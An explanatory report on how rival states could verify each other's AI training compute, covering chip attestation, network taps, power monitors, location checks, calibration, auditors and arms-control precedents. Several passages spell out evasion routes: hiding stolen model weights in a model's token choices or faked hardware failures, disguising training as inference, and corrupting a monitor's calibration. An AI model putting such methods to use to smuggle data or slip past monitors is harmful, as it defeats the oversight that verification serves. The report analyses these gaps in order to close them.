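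If the United States wanted to verify a Chinese training run on Nvidia chips, American inspectors would probably trust Nvidia's certificates, as long as nobody had broken into the chips. But the Chinese prover would have reason to worry that the chips could spy on it or shut it down, and Chinese authorities have already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. So attestation fits best where the verifier trusts the chip maker, the prover can't influence the chip maker, and the prover has accepted the risk of using foreign chips. A US check on exported chips in a friendly country might meet these conditions.

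A neutral chip maker would help only partly. Companies in several countries supply the design tools, manufacturing equipment and packaging for an advanced chip, and any of them might introduce a flaw.

### Can rivals build hardware that both trust?

Supporters of hardware verification have three main replies. The simplest is to publish the design. Aarne and Petrie point to OpenTitan and Caliptra, open-source projects for the security component at the root of a chip's chain of trust. Experts from any country can examine these designs, but not Nvidia's.

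Even a public design can contain a weakness that looks like an ordinary technical choice. Some experts have long suspected that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rivals develop a new design together and require a reason for every decision. This should work better for the processor's logic and software, whose correctness experts can partly prove mathematically, than for the enclosure, where the science is less mature. Publishing a design also doesn't show that a factory followed it. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design.

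Another reply is to use several manufacturers. Each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and every device would contain both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. A cheat would have to compromise both processors in the same way to falsify a count. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs weren't colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5% of the chip's cost to 10%.

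However, both blocs have to trust the component that compares the two outputs. Aarne and Petrie propose protecting it with nested enclosures, one from each bloc, but leave the details open. The arrangement also creates a new danger, because a bloc that could make its own processor give a wrong answer on command could lock its rival's chips.

The third reply is for both sides to watch production and inspect samples. Staff from each bloc would be present in the factory, and a random draw would decide which laboratory tested which chips. Another random draw would assign finished devices to customers, so a state couldn't arrange to buy a batch it had sabotaged. Inspectors would also take a random sample, perhaps one device in 1,000, for extensive tests and detailed imaging.

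At that rate, if a batch contains 1,000 compromised devices, there is a 63% chance that the sample includes at least one. The chance is over 99.9% with 10,000 compromised devices, but only about 10% with 100.

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a compromised device. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching the batch of 1,000 falls to 39%. If the flaw is in the agreed design, every sampled chip will match that design and pass. Inspection is still needed to show that the factory used the published design.

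All three replies apply to future hardware. They don't help anyone check how a factory made the millions of AI chips already in use, or inspect a design that its owner keeps secret. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard based on existing technology, but commercial designs may be too weak. Baker and colleagues suggest building AI chips for speed and separate verification devices for security. The parties could then agree on a simple device, examine it together and attach it to chips that neither side has to trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops one version of this idea, using the data that moves in and out of a cluster.

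## Can devices outside the chip act as independent witnesses?

An AI chip draws current and exchanges data with its neighbours regardless of what its firmware reports. A verifier can measure both with its own instruments on the power and network cables, so it doesn't have to rely on keys that the chip maker installed. These instruments would also work on the millions of chips already in use, which will never have a built-in meter.

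A verifier who uses instruments outside the chip has to rely on people to fit each one to the right cable, make sure that no other cable bypasses it, and calibrate it. Someone also has to guard it, because the prover owns the building. The instrument also contains electronics that either side might have sabotaged. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore assumes constant monitoring of the cabling, of who enters the data centre and what equipment they touch, and of any suspicious radio or acoustic signals.

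### How a network tap works

Much of the published work on network taps comes from one researcher, Naci Cankaya, who wrote that draft and is the lead author of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The paper designs a tap for the links between a data centre and the outside world. A secret training run is of little use if its results can't leave the building, so the tap aims to make smuggling them out infeasible. Outgoing data would pass through it roughly as follows:

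1. A device called an active warden overwrites the parts of each data packet that could hide a message, such as padding and port numbers. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
2. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres with their cores fused together, copies the light in the cable. The data continues to its destination while the tap reads the copy.
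3. The tap hashes the packets in groups, without interpreting their contents.
4. Only the hashes go to the verifier, over a separate fibre. Another splitter gives the prover the same signal. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
5. Both sides write down when each hash arrived. The tap sends no times of its own, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry stolen data.
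6. The prover keeps the plaintext and a list of what each stretch of traffic contained. Months later, the verifier can challenge random hashes, and the matching data goes into a sealed room for replay.

The active warden overwrites some fields with random numbers, and whoever chose those numbers could use them to send messages. The prover and verifier therefore choose them together. Each side's device commits to a number, then both devices reveal their numbers and the warden combines them bit by bit. If the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101, with a 1 wherever the two differ. Neither side can control the result unless it knows the other's number in advance.

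This kind of tap also partly serves as a timestamp authority. The verifier holds each hash from the moment the traffic passes, so the prover can't backdate the record or prepare several versions of it.

### What the tap would miss

The largest remaining leak is in the model's own answers. A prover could slightly alter the words that a model chooses so that they spell out stolen data. Replay catches most such changes, but it has to tolerate small rounding differences, which leaves room for about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the paper calculates

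200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a model of one terabyte would leak out in under three days. Exact replay would close most of this gap.

A prover could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in the moment each answer breaks off. About 96 failures a day would be normal for a cluster of this size, and each could carry about 13 bits. The total of about 1,000 bits a day is far too few to send a model, but enough to send the answers to a few yes-or-no questions.

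The tap also doesn't capture computation that stays inside the building. To observe that, the verifier would need taps between the servers, like the one in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap on the links between racks still misses traffic within each rack. These internal links are also so fast that, by Baker and colleagues' estimate, storing everything from one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. The taps would therefore have to record random samples or process the data as it passed.

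The design works only if the tapped cables are the only way for data to leave the prover's machines. The paper leaves physical security to others, along with the risk that the machines could send data out through radio waves, the power line or heat.

### Who makes the tap?

Either side can take an optical splitter to a laboratory and confirm it is only glass. The electronics behind it are harder to check, because even turning light into bits requires a complex signal processor. The low-trust draft cites the experience of nuclear arms control, where researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. It quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

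Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, calls the taps a critical point of failure for both parties. He proposes that the verifier and the prover each use their own hashing device instead of sharing one that both must trust, with splitters that let each check the other's output. He would also build the taps from fixed circuits that run no software, which leaves an attacker much less to exploit.

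An attested network card is easier to install than a separate tap, but a verifier would have to trust the card's manufacturer, as with an attested AI chip. Some network cards, known as data processing units or DPUs, have their own processors and could hash all of a server's traffic and sign the result. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, compares hashing speeds on such a card and on ordinary processors. The card sits inside the prover's server and runs updatable software. Its main advantage over an attested AI chip is its simpler job. It might suit a regulator checking a domestic company, but a rival state would have good reason to insist on its own tap.

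Network cards could also limit traffic instead of recording it. Chips usually exchange much more data during training than during inference, so capping traffic between groups of chips could block large training runs while still letting the chips answer users. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports experiments in which such limits separated training from inference. The verifier doesn't need to inspect the data, but must still know that the card enforces the cap and that nobody has added another cable.

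Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), the firm is working on a pilot that combines taps and replay on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. The safeguards that depend on people are further behind. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a status report by Amodo that rates two essentials, physical security and proof that the taps are properly installed, as "not on track".

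### Timed memory challenges

A tap records data in motion but not data that stays in a machine's memory. To check the memory, a verifier can request a random piece of the data it is supposed to hold and time the response. Working memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds and a disk takes much longer, so a late response suggests that the machine fetched the data from somewhere else.

The verifier can use the same method to show that a machine holds nothing else. It fills all the memory with random data, which the machine can't compress, and then asks for pieces at random. If the prover has kept a hidden model in 10% of the memory, it must have discarded 10% of the random data, and 20 requests have an 88% chance of hitting a missing piece. The low-trust draft estimates that it would take tens of minutes to fill the working memory of a group of servers and hours to fill their built-in disks.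 The machines couldn't do other work in the meantime.

Another server nearby can answer a memory challenge almost as quickly as the server being tested. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. The verifier may therefore need to place a probe close to every server or disconnect the servers from each other during the test. The draft treats memory challenges as an optional addition to taps.

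### How much computing can a power meter rule out?

Every operation uses energy, but an electricity meter outside the site reveals little about the computation inside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calculates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which a power company can see but can't distinguish from other large loads by size alone.

A meter inside the site does better, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that it is still a weak check on its own because the energy used per operation varies too much. On an Nvidia A100, multiplying matrices took between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the number format. Even when the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range is 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, because some data values take more energy to multiply than others.

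A cheat can run the declared work on cheap data, then spend the energy it saved on hidden work. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, measured in the same units, has to stay below two limits:

energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = (1 − h) × 2

Here 0.51 is the energy per operation of the hidden work that uses the least energy, which is done in 8-bit numbers, and 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The factor of 2 is there because the chip's peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers. The two limits meet at 1.16, when h is 0.42. In the worst case, then, the meter can't rule out 1.16 times as many hidden operations as the chip could do if it spent the whole period on declared work.

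That worst case may be unreachable, because it assumes the cheater has every advantage at once. In a real test, the researchers hid work worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity while matching the energy use of an honest run. The true limit is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

Extra information narrows the range. If the verifier can assume that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, as serious training probably would, the upper limit falls to 0.66. If it instead reruns the declared work to measure its energy use, and also knows the chip's clock speed, the limit falls to 0.34. Without the clock speed, which nobody can yet read securely from outside the chip, the limit stays near 1. With every restriction that Kimpson and colleagues consider, including one on the kind of hidden work, the limit falls to 0.059.

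These results come from one type of chip, and the researchers used its built-in energy counter in place of an external meter. They also assume that nobody can corrupt the meter and that the declared work really took place. They don't extend the formula to a whole data centre, where the prover could choose how to spread the work among thousands of chips.

### Telling training from inference

How the current varies over time is more informative than the total, because a model in training repeatedly pauses to update its parameters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that senses changes in current, around the power supply of an H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their software distinguished training, inference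 and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, testing each disguise against software that had learned from the others. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixed inference with brief updates to a small set of added parameters, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip in current during each update raised this rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a prover that used them would need more chips or more time.

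Putting a coil on every chip's power supply would require a lot of equipment inside the prover's servers. A meter for a whole rack or building would be easier to guard, but it would take only about ten readings a second, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), compared with Gargiulo and Kulp's ten million. The meter could still detect the steady rhythm of training steps, though other activity in the building would partly obscure it. The coil doesn't register steady current, so a verifier would need a meter as well to learn both the type and the amount of computing.

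Gargiulo and Kulp's software learned from examples of training, so it might miss training disguised in a new way. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) described a monitor that learns only from permitted work, in this case idling and inference, and raises an alarm at anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current, including training under five disguises. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows of prohibited training. When he hid training by alternating it with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

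One false alarm every 8.8 hours is a good rate in a laboratory but would be far too high for a cluster. If every chip in a 16,384-chip cluster had a monitor with that rate, inspectors would receive about 1,860 false alarms an hour. They could choose to respond only when many monitors raised the alarm together, since a large training run uses many chips at once. This would work only if false alarms didn't also occur on many chips at once, for example after a software update.

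The monitor suits a site that has promised to do no training. If a site is allowed to train some models, a forbidden training run could look much the same as a permitted one.

### Whoever supervises the calibration is an anchor

The reliability of Kimpson's monitor depends on its reference recording of permitted work. When he left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which any inspector would notice.

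A corrupt recording is much more dangerous. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier records the reference, the monitor's baseline for normal activity will include training. The monitor can then miss hidden training and raise no alarm on declared work, so inspectors see exactly what they would see at an honest site. This can happen even when the coil, cable and software all work correctly. The operator would need to deceive the verifier only once, during the recording.

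Whoever supervises that recording is therefore also an anchor, and the verifier has to trust them as much as the people who built the sensor. Before recording, the supervisor could wipe the machine's memory and load software that both sides had approved. Afterwards, the supervisor could run several known training jobs and confirm that each one set off the alarm. A monitor that had learned to accept training would probably fail this test, though it might pass if the prover had used a type of training the test left out. The supervisor could also hash the finished reference and log the hash publicly, so that nobody could secretly replace the recording later.

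The supervisor needs to know that the machine is doing only inference, but the prover may not want to reveal which model it runs or what its customers ask. It would also be hard to calibrate only once, because a new model or a software update could change the pattern of the current. Each new recording would give the prover another chance to corrupt it.

Other sensors have the same weakness to different degrees. A power meter that reads 10% low misses 10% of the electricity. A tap needs less calibration because a hash either matches or doesn't, but someone still has to confirm that it covers every cable.

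### Where is the chip?

None of these instruments helps if the prover moves the chips to a building that has no sensors. A verifier can check a chip's location from a distance by using landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so

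maximum distance = speed of signal × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds each way, and the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres. Light in optical fibre travels about a third slower, so the limit falls to about 1,000 kilometres. The larger figure is safer when verifying a state's claims, because a state could use a radio link to carry the signal at nearly full speed.

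Suppose a company in Singapore buys chips that it may not send to mainland China. The island of Hainan, off China's southern coast, is roughly 2,000 kilometres away, so even at the speed of light a signal would take more than 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Hainan or anywhere farther away. It may still have moved to a neighbouring country, and narrowing the area would require more landmarks.

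A prover can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so it can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A chip that is where its owner says it is can also seem too far away, since internet cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. A slow reply is therefore a reason to repeat the test or send an inspector, not proof of smuggling.

The method still depends on the chip maker, because the signature has to come from a key inside the chip. If someone extracts that key, an ordinary computer near the landmark can answer while the chip runs on another continent. The landmark's owner has to be honest too, since a dishonest one could report 10 milliseconds when the landmark measured 40. Using landmarks with different owners would make false reports harder to sustain.

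The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips to prevent smuggling to China. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia had not publicly confirmed that the technology was ready.

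The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. By November it was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the annual defence bill, whose final text negotiators expected to release in December. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a layperson's reading of the committee's version, points out that the bill doesn't require timed signals. The Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead, and would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose a requirement. Rehman wants any inspections to be random or at very short notice. Newsroom America lists company attestations as a further option. If the department accepted those alone, it would again rely on the owner's word.

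## Who could run the anchors, and what would make them independent?

Public logs, network taps and power meters need someone to hold the signing keys, guard the instruments, supervise calibration and decide what to report. The candidates are chip makers, private auditors, national AI institutes, neutral states, an international agency and an office that the rivals run together. An organisation can be independent of a developer and still depend on the developer's government, so it helps to ask the same six questions about each candidate.

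Whoever appoints the head of an inspectorate can dismiss one who reports unwelcome results. Whoever pays for the inspections can cut the budget or hire someone else next year. A government can order staff who live under its laws to keep quiet, and a supplier can build a flaw into the instruments it provides. Inspectors with poor access may see only the documents the prover hands over, never the machines. A prover that can veto publication can suppress findings.

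| Operator | Who appoints its head? | Who pays? | Whose law? | Whose equipment? | What access? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Its board | Chip buyers | Its home country's | Its own | Signals from its own chips | The company |
| Private auditor | Its owners or board | Usually the developer | That of the country where it works | Mostly the developer's | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the contract |
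| National institute | Its government | Taxpayers | Its home country's | Its own and the developer's | Voluntary in the United States | Its government |
| Neutral state | Its government | Its taxpayers or the treaty parties | Its own | Mostly imported | Whatever the treaty allows | Depends on the treaty |
| International agency | Member states | Member states | A treaty, plus local law during visits | Its own, from several countries | Whatever the treaty allows | Its governing board |
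| Joint secretariat | Both rivals | Both rivals | A treaty, plus each rival's law at home | Supplied by both | Narrow records, with inspections on request | Both rivals |

The last three rows describe likely arrangements, since no such body exists yet for AI. For verification between the United States and China, every candidate has trouble with at least one of the questions. Arms-control researchers faced the same difficulty and looked for ways to depend less on whoever runs the instruments.

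### Seismic data that both sides could believe

A seismometer inside a country can detect underground nuclear tests that distant instruments would miss. But the host country controls the site and might alter a reading to hide a test. The monitoring country, which usually built the instrument, might hide stolen intelligence in the transmissions or forge a reading to accuse the host of testing.

It is better for the instrument to send each reading unencrypted, with a short code computed from the reading and a secret key. The host can then see what is leaving its territory but can't change a reading without invalidating the code. Encrypting the readings would also prevent changes, but would hide their contents from the host. However, the monitor also knows the key, so it could forge a reading, and other countries couldn't tell which side was lying.

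*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) describes a solution from Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, that chains together two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied. For example, the host and the monitor might each attach a sealed unit with its own secret key, and a reading would count only if it carried valid codes from both units. The monitor's code would no longer match if the host changed a magnitude of 4.1 to 3.1, and any reading the monitor invented would lack the host's code.

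Nobody has to keep any of the data secret. Every party would have to cooperate to forge the data, and no party can discredit it alone. An outside arbiter can confirm that a reading is authentic. Simmons concluded that nearly two decades of work had produced a complete technical solution.

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty applies related ideas worldwide and plans for 337 monitoring facilities. Host countries operate the stations, while the treaty organisation in Vienna sets the standards and pays for the main ones. The stations digitally sign their data and send them to Vienna, and member states can obtain both the raw data and the organisation's analysis. Each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test, so the organisation doesn't have to accuse any country and host countries can't veto an accusation.

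A power meter in a data centre could use the same design, with one signing unit from each rival and perhaps a third from an international body. But Simmons assumed that the instrument worked and that cheats would attack only its data. The signatures would not reveal power drawn through a second cable that bypassed the meter.

Governments can also check a suspicious seismic station's readings against those from their own stations, because a large explosion shakes instruments in many countries. AI inspectors would lack this safeguard, since a training run produces no signal that a meter abroad could record. They would therefore rely much more on the people who install and guard each instrument.

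### Declarations and inspections

Nuclear safeguards start from the host's own records. A state tells the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then count and weigh samples, read the agency's cameras and check its seals. They compare the results with the accounts:

unexplained material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

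The gap is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. The agency has to judge whether the gap is too large for measurement error to explain.

Inspectors could keep similar accounts for chips. A cluster of 16,384 chips has about 11.8 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose the owner declares 9 million for training, 2 million for inference and 0.5 million for repairs and idle time. That leaves about 300,000 chip-hours unexplained. At 40% of peak speed, the chips could perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in that time, far below 10^25. But the same gap every month would add up to 10^25 in about two years, so inspectors would have to track the running total as well as each month's figure.

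Such accounts don't cover chips that the owner never declared. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, where inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that the state had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement the agency introduced in 1997, states provide much more information and let inspectors visit some places beyond the declared sites.

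The IAEA is a limited precedent for the United States and China because, as recognised nuclear-weapon states, both choose which civilian facilities to open to the agency, and neither has to open its weapons programme. The United States and the Soviet Union mostly checked each other directly. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2023), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, covers their missile treaties under bilateral verification. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it lists data exchanges, limits on where missiles could be, and "national technical means" (a state's own satellites and other remote sensors). That treaty also let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

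### Chip makers and national institutes

Chip makers already hold the keys and the customer lists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to verify where exported chips are, who uses them and whether they are used for a banned purpose. It considers three possible operators: the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the exporters themselves and accredited outside auditors.

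An exporter knows its customers best, but it earns money from each sale and may lose a customer by reporting a problem. The bureau has no sales to protect, but it serves the United States, one of the two rivals. Either could help enforce US export rules. Avellar and Grunewald think the methods could also help monitor future international agreements, but China would have little reason to accept the findings of a US bureau or a US exporter.

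National AI institutes have more expertise and don't sell chips. The best-known American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. Several leading developers let CAISI test their models, but the testing is voluntary and CAISI can't block a release.

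Events in 2026 showed how much control the White House has over CAISI. In April, the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. The order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to models before release, so that it can test them against a classified benchmark. The US government may find the results useful, but it could hardly show the Chinese government the evidence behind them, because the benchmark is classified.

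China has a similar problem. Many ministries and a new network of technical institutions have a say, but Asia Society finds that Beijing still lacks an evaluator with clear authority over frontier AI. In both countries, the people who can test models mostly lack the power to make decisions, and the officials who have that power lack the expertise.

Institutes could still start by exchanging testing methods. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, argues that one of the most valuable things the two countries could share is how they test for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or escaping human control. Each institute could then check its own developers using methods the other understood. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how either country would confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

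### Private auditors

Companies already let accountants and security testers see confidential information under strict terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar profession to check AI developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would interview staff and see non-public material such as training processes, compute allocation and governance records. Many of the contributors work at organisations that assess AI, so they have a professional interest in a larger market for audits. They have also seen the obstacles firsthand.

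The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, the best that auditors achieve today, they examine particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, which the contributors recommend as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors examine the whole company, have more access and take less on trust. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

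A treaty verifier would need something like AAL-4, because it must assume the prover may be lying. Today's auditors would struggle with the invented translation run described earlier, because the developer would supply a complete and consistent set of documents. Audited compute disclosures are more useful where a company might slightly misstate its figures but wouldn't fabricate a whole run.

The contributors also worry that under the usual arrangement, where the developer chooses and pays the auditor, a strict auditor may not get another contract. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One possibility is for all developers to pay into a common fund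 and for a regulator to assign the auditors.

Another recommendation is an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could withdraw the accreditation of an auditor that is careless or gives in to pressure. These safeguards would do more to protect an auditor from a company than from a government that licenses the auditor and employs the overseer.

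METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example of outside review in October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

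According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers typically give outside assessors confidential information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when these assessments take place, what they cover and what the assessors publish.

Competitors could audit each other. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Neither would have had a reason to go easy on the other. But tests of public models don't reveal how much compute went into training, and a company would be much more reluctant to let a competitor inspect its training cluster.

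Independent audits now have at least nominal political support in the United States. After a White House meeting in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the commitment calls for outside evaluation and for an independent committee of each company's board to review progress reports on internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, so a company could break its promise and dismiss its auditor without breaking any law.

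### The case for Australia

A country with no leading AI developers has less reason to cheat as an inspector. An inspector from a country with frontier labs might go easy on those labs, or use an inspection to steal a rival's methods for them. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, proposes Australia, which has no frontier lab, for the role.

Australia also has experience with treaties. When a single state could block the test-ban treaty in 1996, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. Its safeguards office oversees its nuclear and chemical obligations and researches new ways to verify them. Its AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in December 2025 with A$29.9 million over four years, has no explicit role in verification. The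 article recommends that the office and the institute design a joint research programme. They could test instruments such as power monitors in some of Australia's 160 data centres.

The article admits that Beijing and Washington would be unlikely to trust Australia equally, because it is a US ally. Australia's AI Safety Institute also has a working arrangement with Anthropic, one of the companies it might have to check. Australia therefore makes more sense as one contributor to a larger body than as the only inspector.

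Having no frontier labs helps keep a country impartial, but it also makes the country easier to fool, because few people there have managed a frontier training run. It could hire experts from abroad, but most of them have worked for American or Chinese developers. Australia's proposed programme would help, since engineers can learn to recognise a training run from a power trace without having built a leading model.

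### An agency or a joint secretariat?

An international agency could draw staff and equipment from many countries, so no single government would control it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements (2024)* draws lessons from the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). An AI agency would need strong technical staff because AI changes quickly. It might also have to offer something in return for inspections. The IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry, so an AI agency might share safe AI applications with its members.

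Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at MIRI, drafted an agreement to prevent the premature development of superintelligent AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition with its own technical body. The body would pass all its information to both governments, and both would also continue their own verification, so neither would have to accept the body's conclusions on trust. If the body missed a suspicious cluster, either government could find it in the shared data or with its own satellites.

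Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a smaller arrangement for two rivals that continue to compete but want to avoid surprises. Each would declare any training run above an agreed size in advance and let the other side monitor it. National laws would require developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly governed technical secretariat would then

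1. receive a narrow set of authenticated records on chip use,
2. compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and
3. request "managed access", meaning a visit under agreed restrictions, if something didn't fit.

The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what follows from it. Daley says a real system would also need other countries that host chips and cloud services to cooperate.

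Joint control prevents either rival from running the office alone, but it can lead to deadlock. If the Chinese and American heads both have to approve a finding, the one whose country is accused can block it. To get around this, the secretariat could borrow an idea from test-ban monitoring and send every signed reading to both governments at the same moment, letting each draw its own conclusions. A veto would then delay a joint report but would not hide the evidence.

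Equipment is another problem, and the two sides would do well to work on it before any treaty. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points to the US-Soviet Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent. In 1988 each country's scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, so both sides could see how well the methods worked. A similar experiment for AI could put American and Chinese meters on the same rack of chips while it ran known training jobs, so neither side would need to reveal a valuable model.

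Daley's secretariat works only if both rivals want it. A country that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to warn the other of its next large training run. Daley assumes that neither side expects this, but doesn't claim to have shown it.

### Why more access is harder to accept

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspectors would have to visit some of the suspicious sites because seismometers couldn't always distinguish a small test from an earthquake. Daley recounts that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt each government could tolerate.

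Suppose there were 20 suspicious tremors a year and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 15% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 35% chance. Under the deterrence condition given earlier, three inspections would be enough to deter the test if the cheat would lose about seven times as much from being caught as it would gain from testing. With seven inspections, the loss would need to be only about three times the gain. The talks failed, partly over other issues, and the treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

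Each extra inspection would have made the United States more confident, but it would also have brought foreign officials into another part of the Soviet Union. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in 1985 that the Americans considered a promise to disarm empty without adequate controls, while the Soviets considered inspections without disarmament "tantamount to espionage".

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this conflict to explain why arms control is so rare. Access that shows whether a state is complying can also reveal weaknesses that its rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. In simplified form, the two sides can agree only if

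least access that satisfies the verifier ≤ most access that the prover can safely allow

If the verifier needs seven inspections and the prover can tolerate only three, rewording the treaty will not resolve the difference. The two sides have to find a method that gives more assurance without increasing the prover's exposure.

AI instruments raise the same conflict. A coil on each chip's power supply can distinguish training from inference much better than an electricity meter for the whole building, but it may also record clues about how the developer trains its models. Inspectors inside the building would learn still more, such as how the owner connects and cools its chips and where its security is weak.

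Cryptography can ease the conflict for some claims. An article in Lawfare argues that privacy-preserving computation, which includes zero-knowledge proofs, could let the United States and China verify each other's compliance without revealing their secrets. These methods could reduce the number of people who need to see a model, but someone would still need to check the cables and look for undeclared machines.

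Daley warns that progress on one part of the problem can make another part worse. Better AI tools would help inspectors find violations, but would also help them infer secrets from data that looked harmless. If the prover responds by releasing less, the verifier is less certain, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more inspections. The danger of exposing secrets may also grow after the data are handed over, because a rival that stores power traces in 2026 can analyse them again in 2029 with a much better model.

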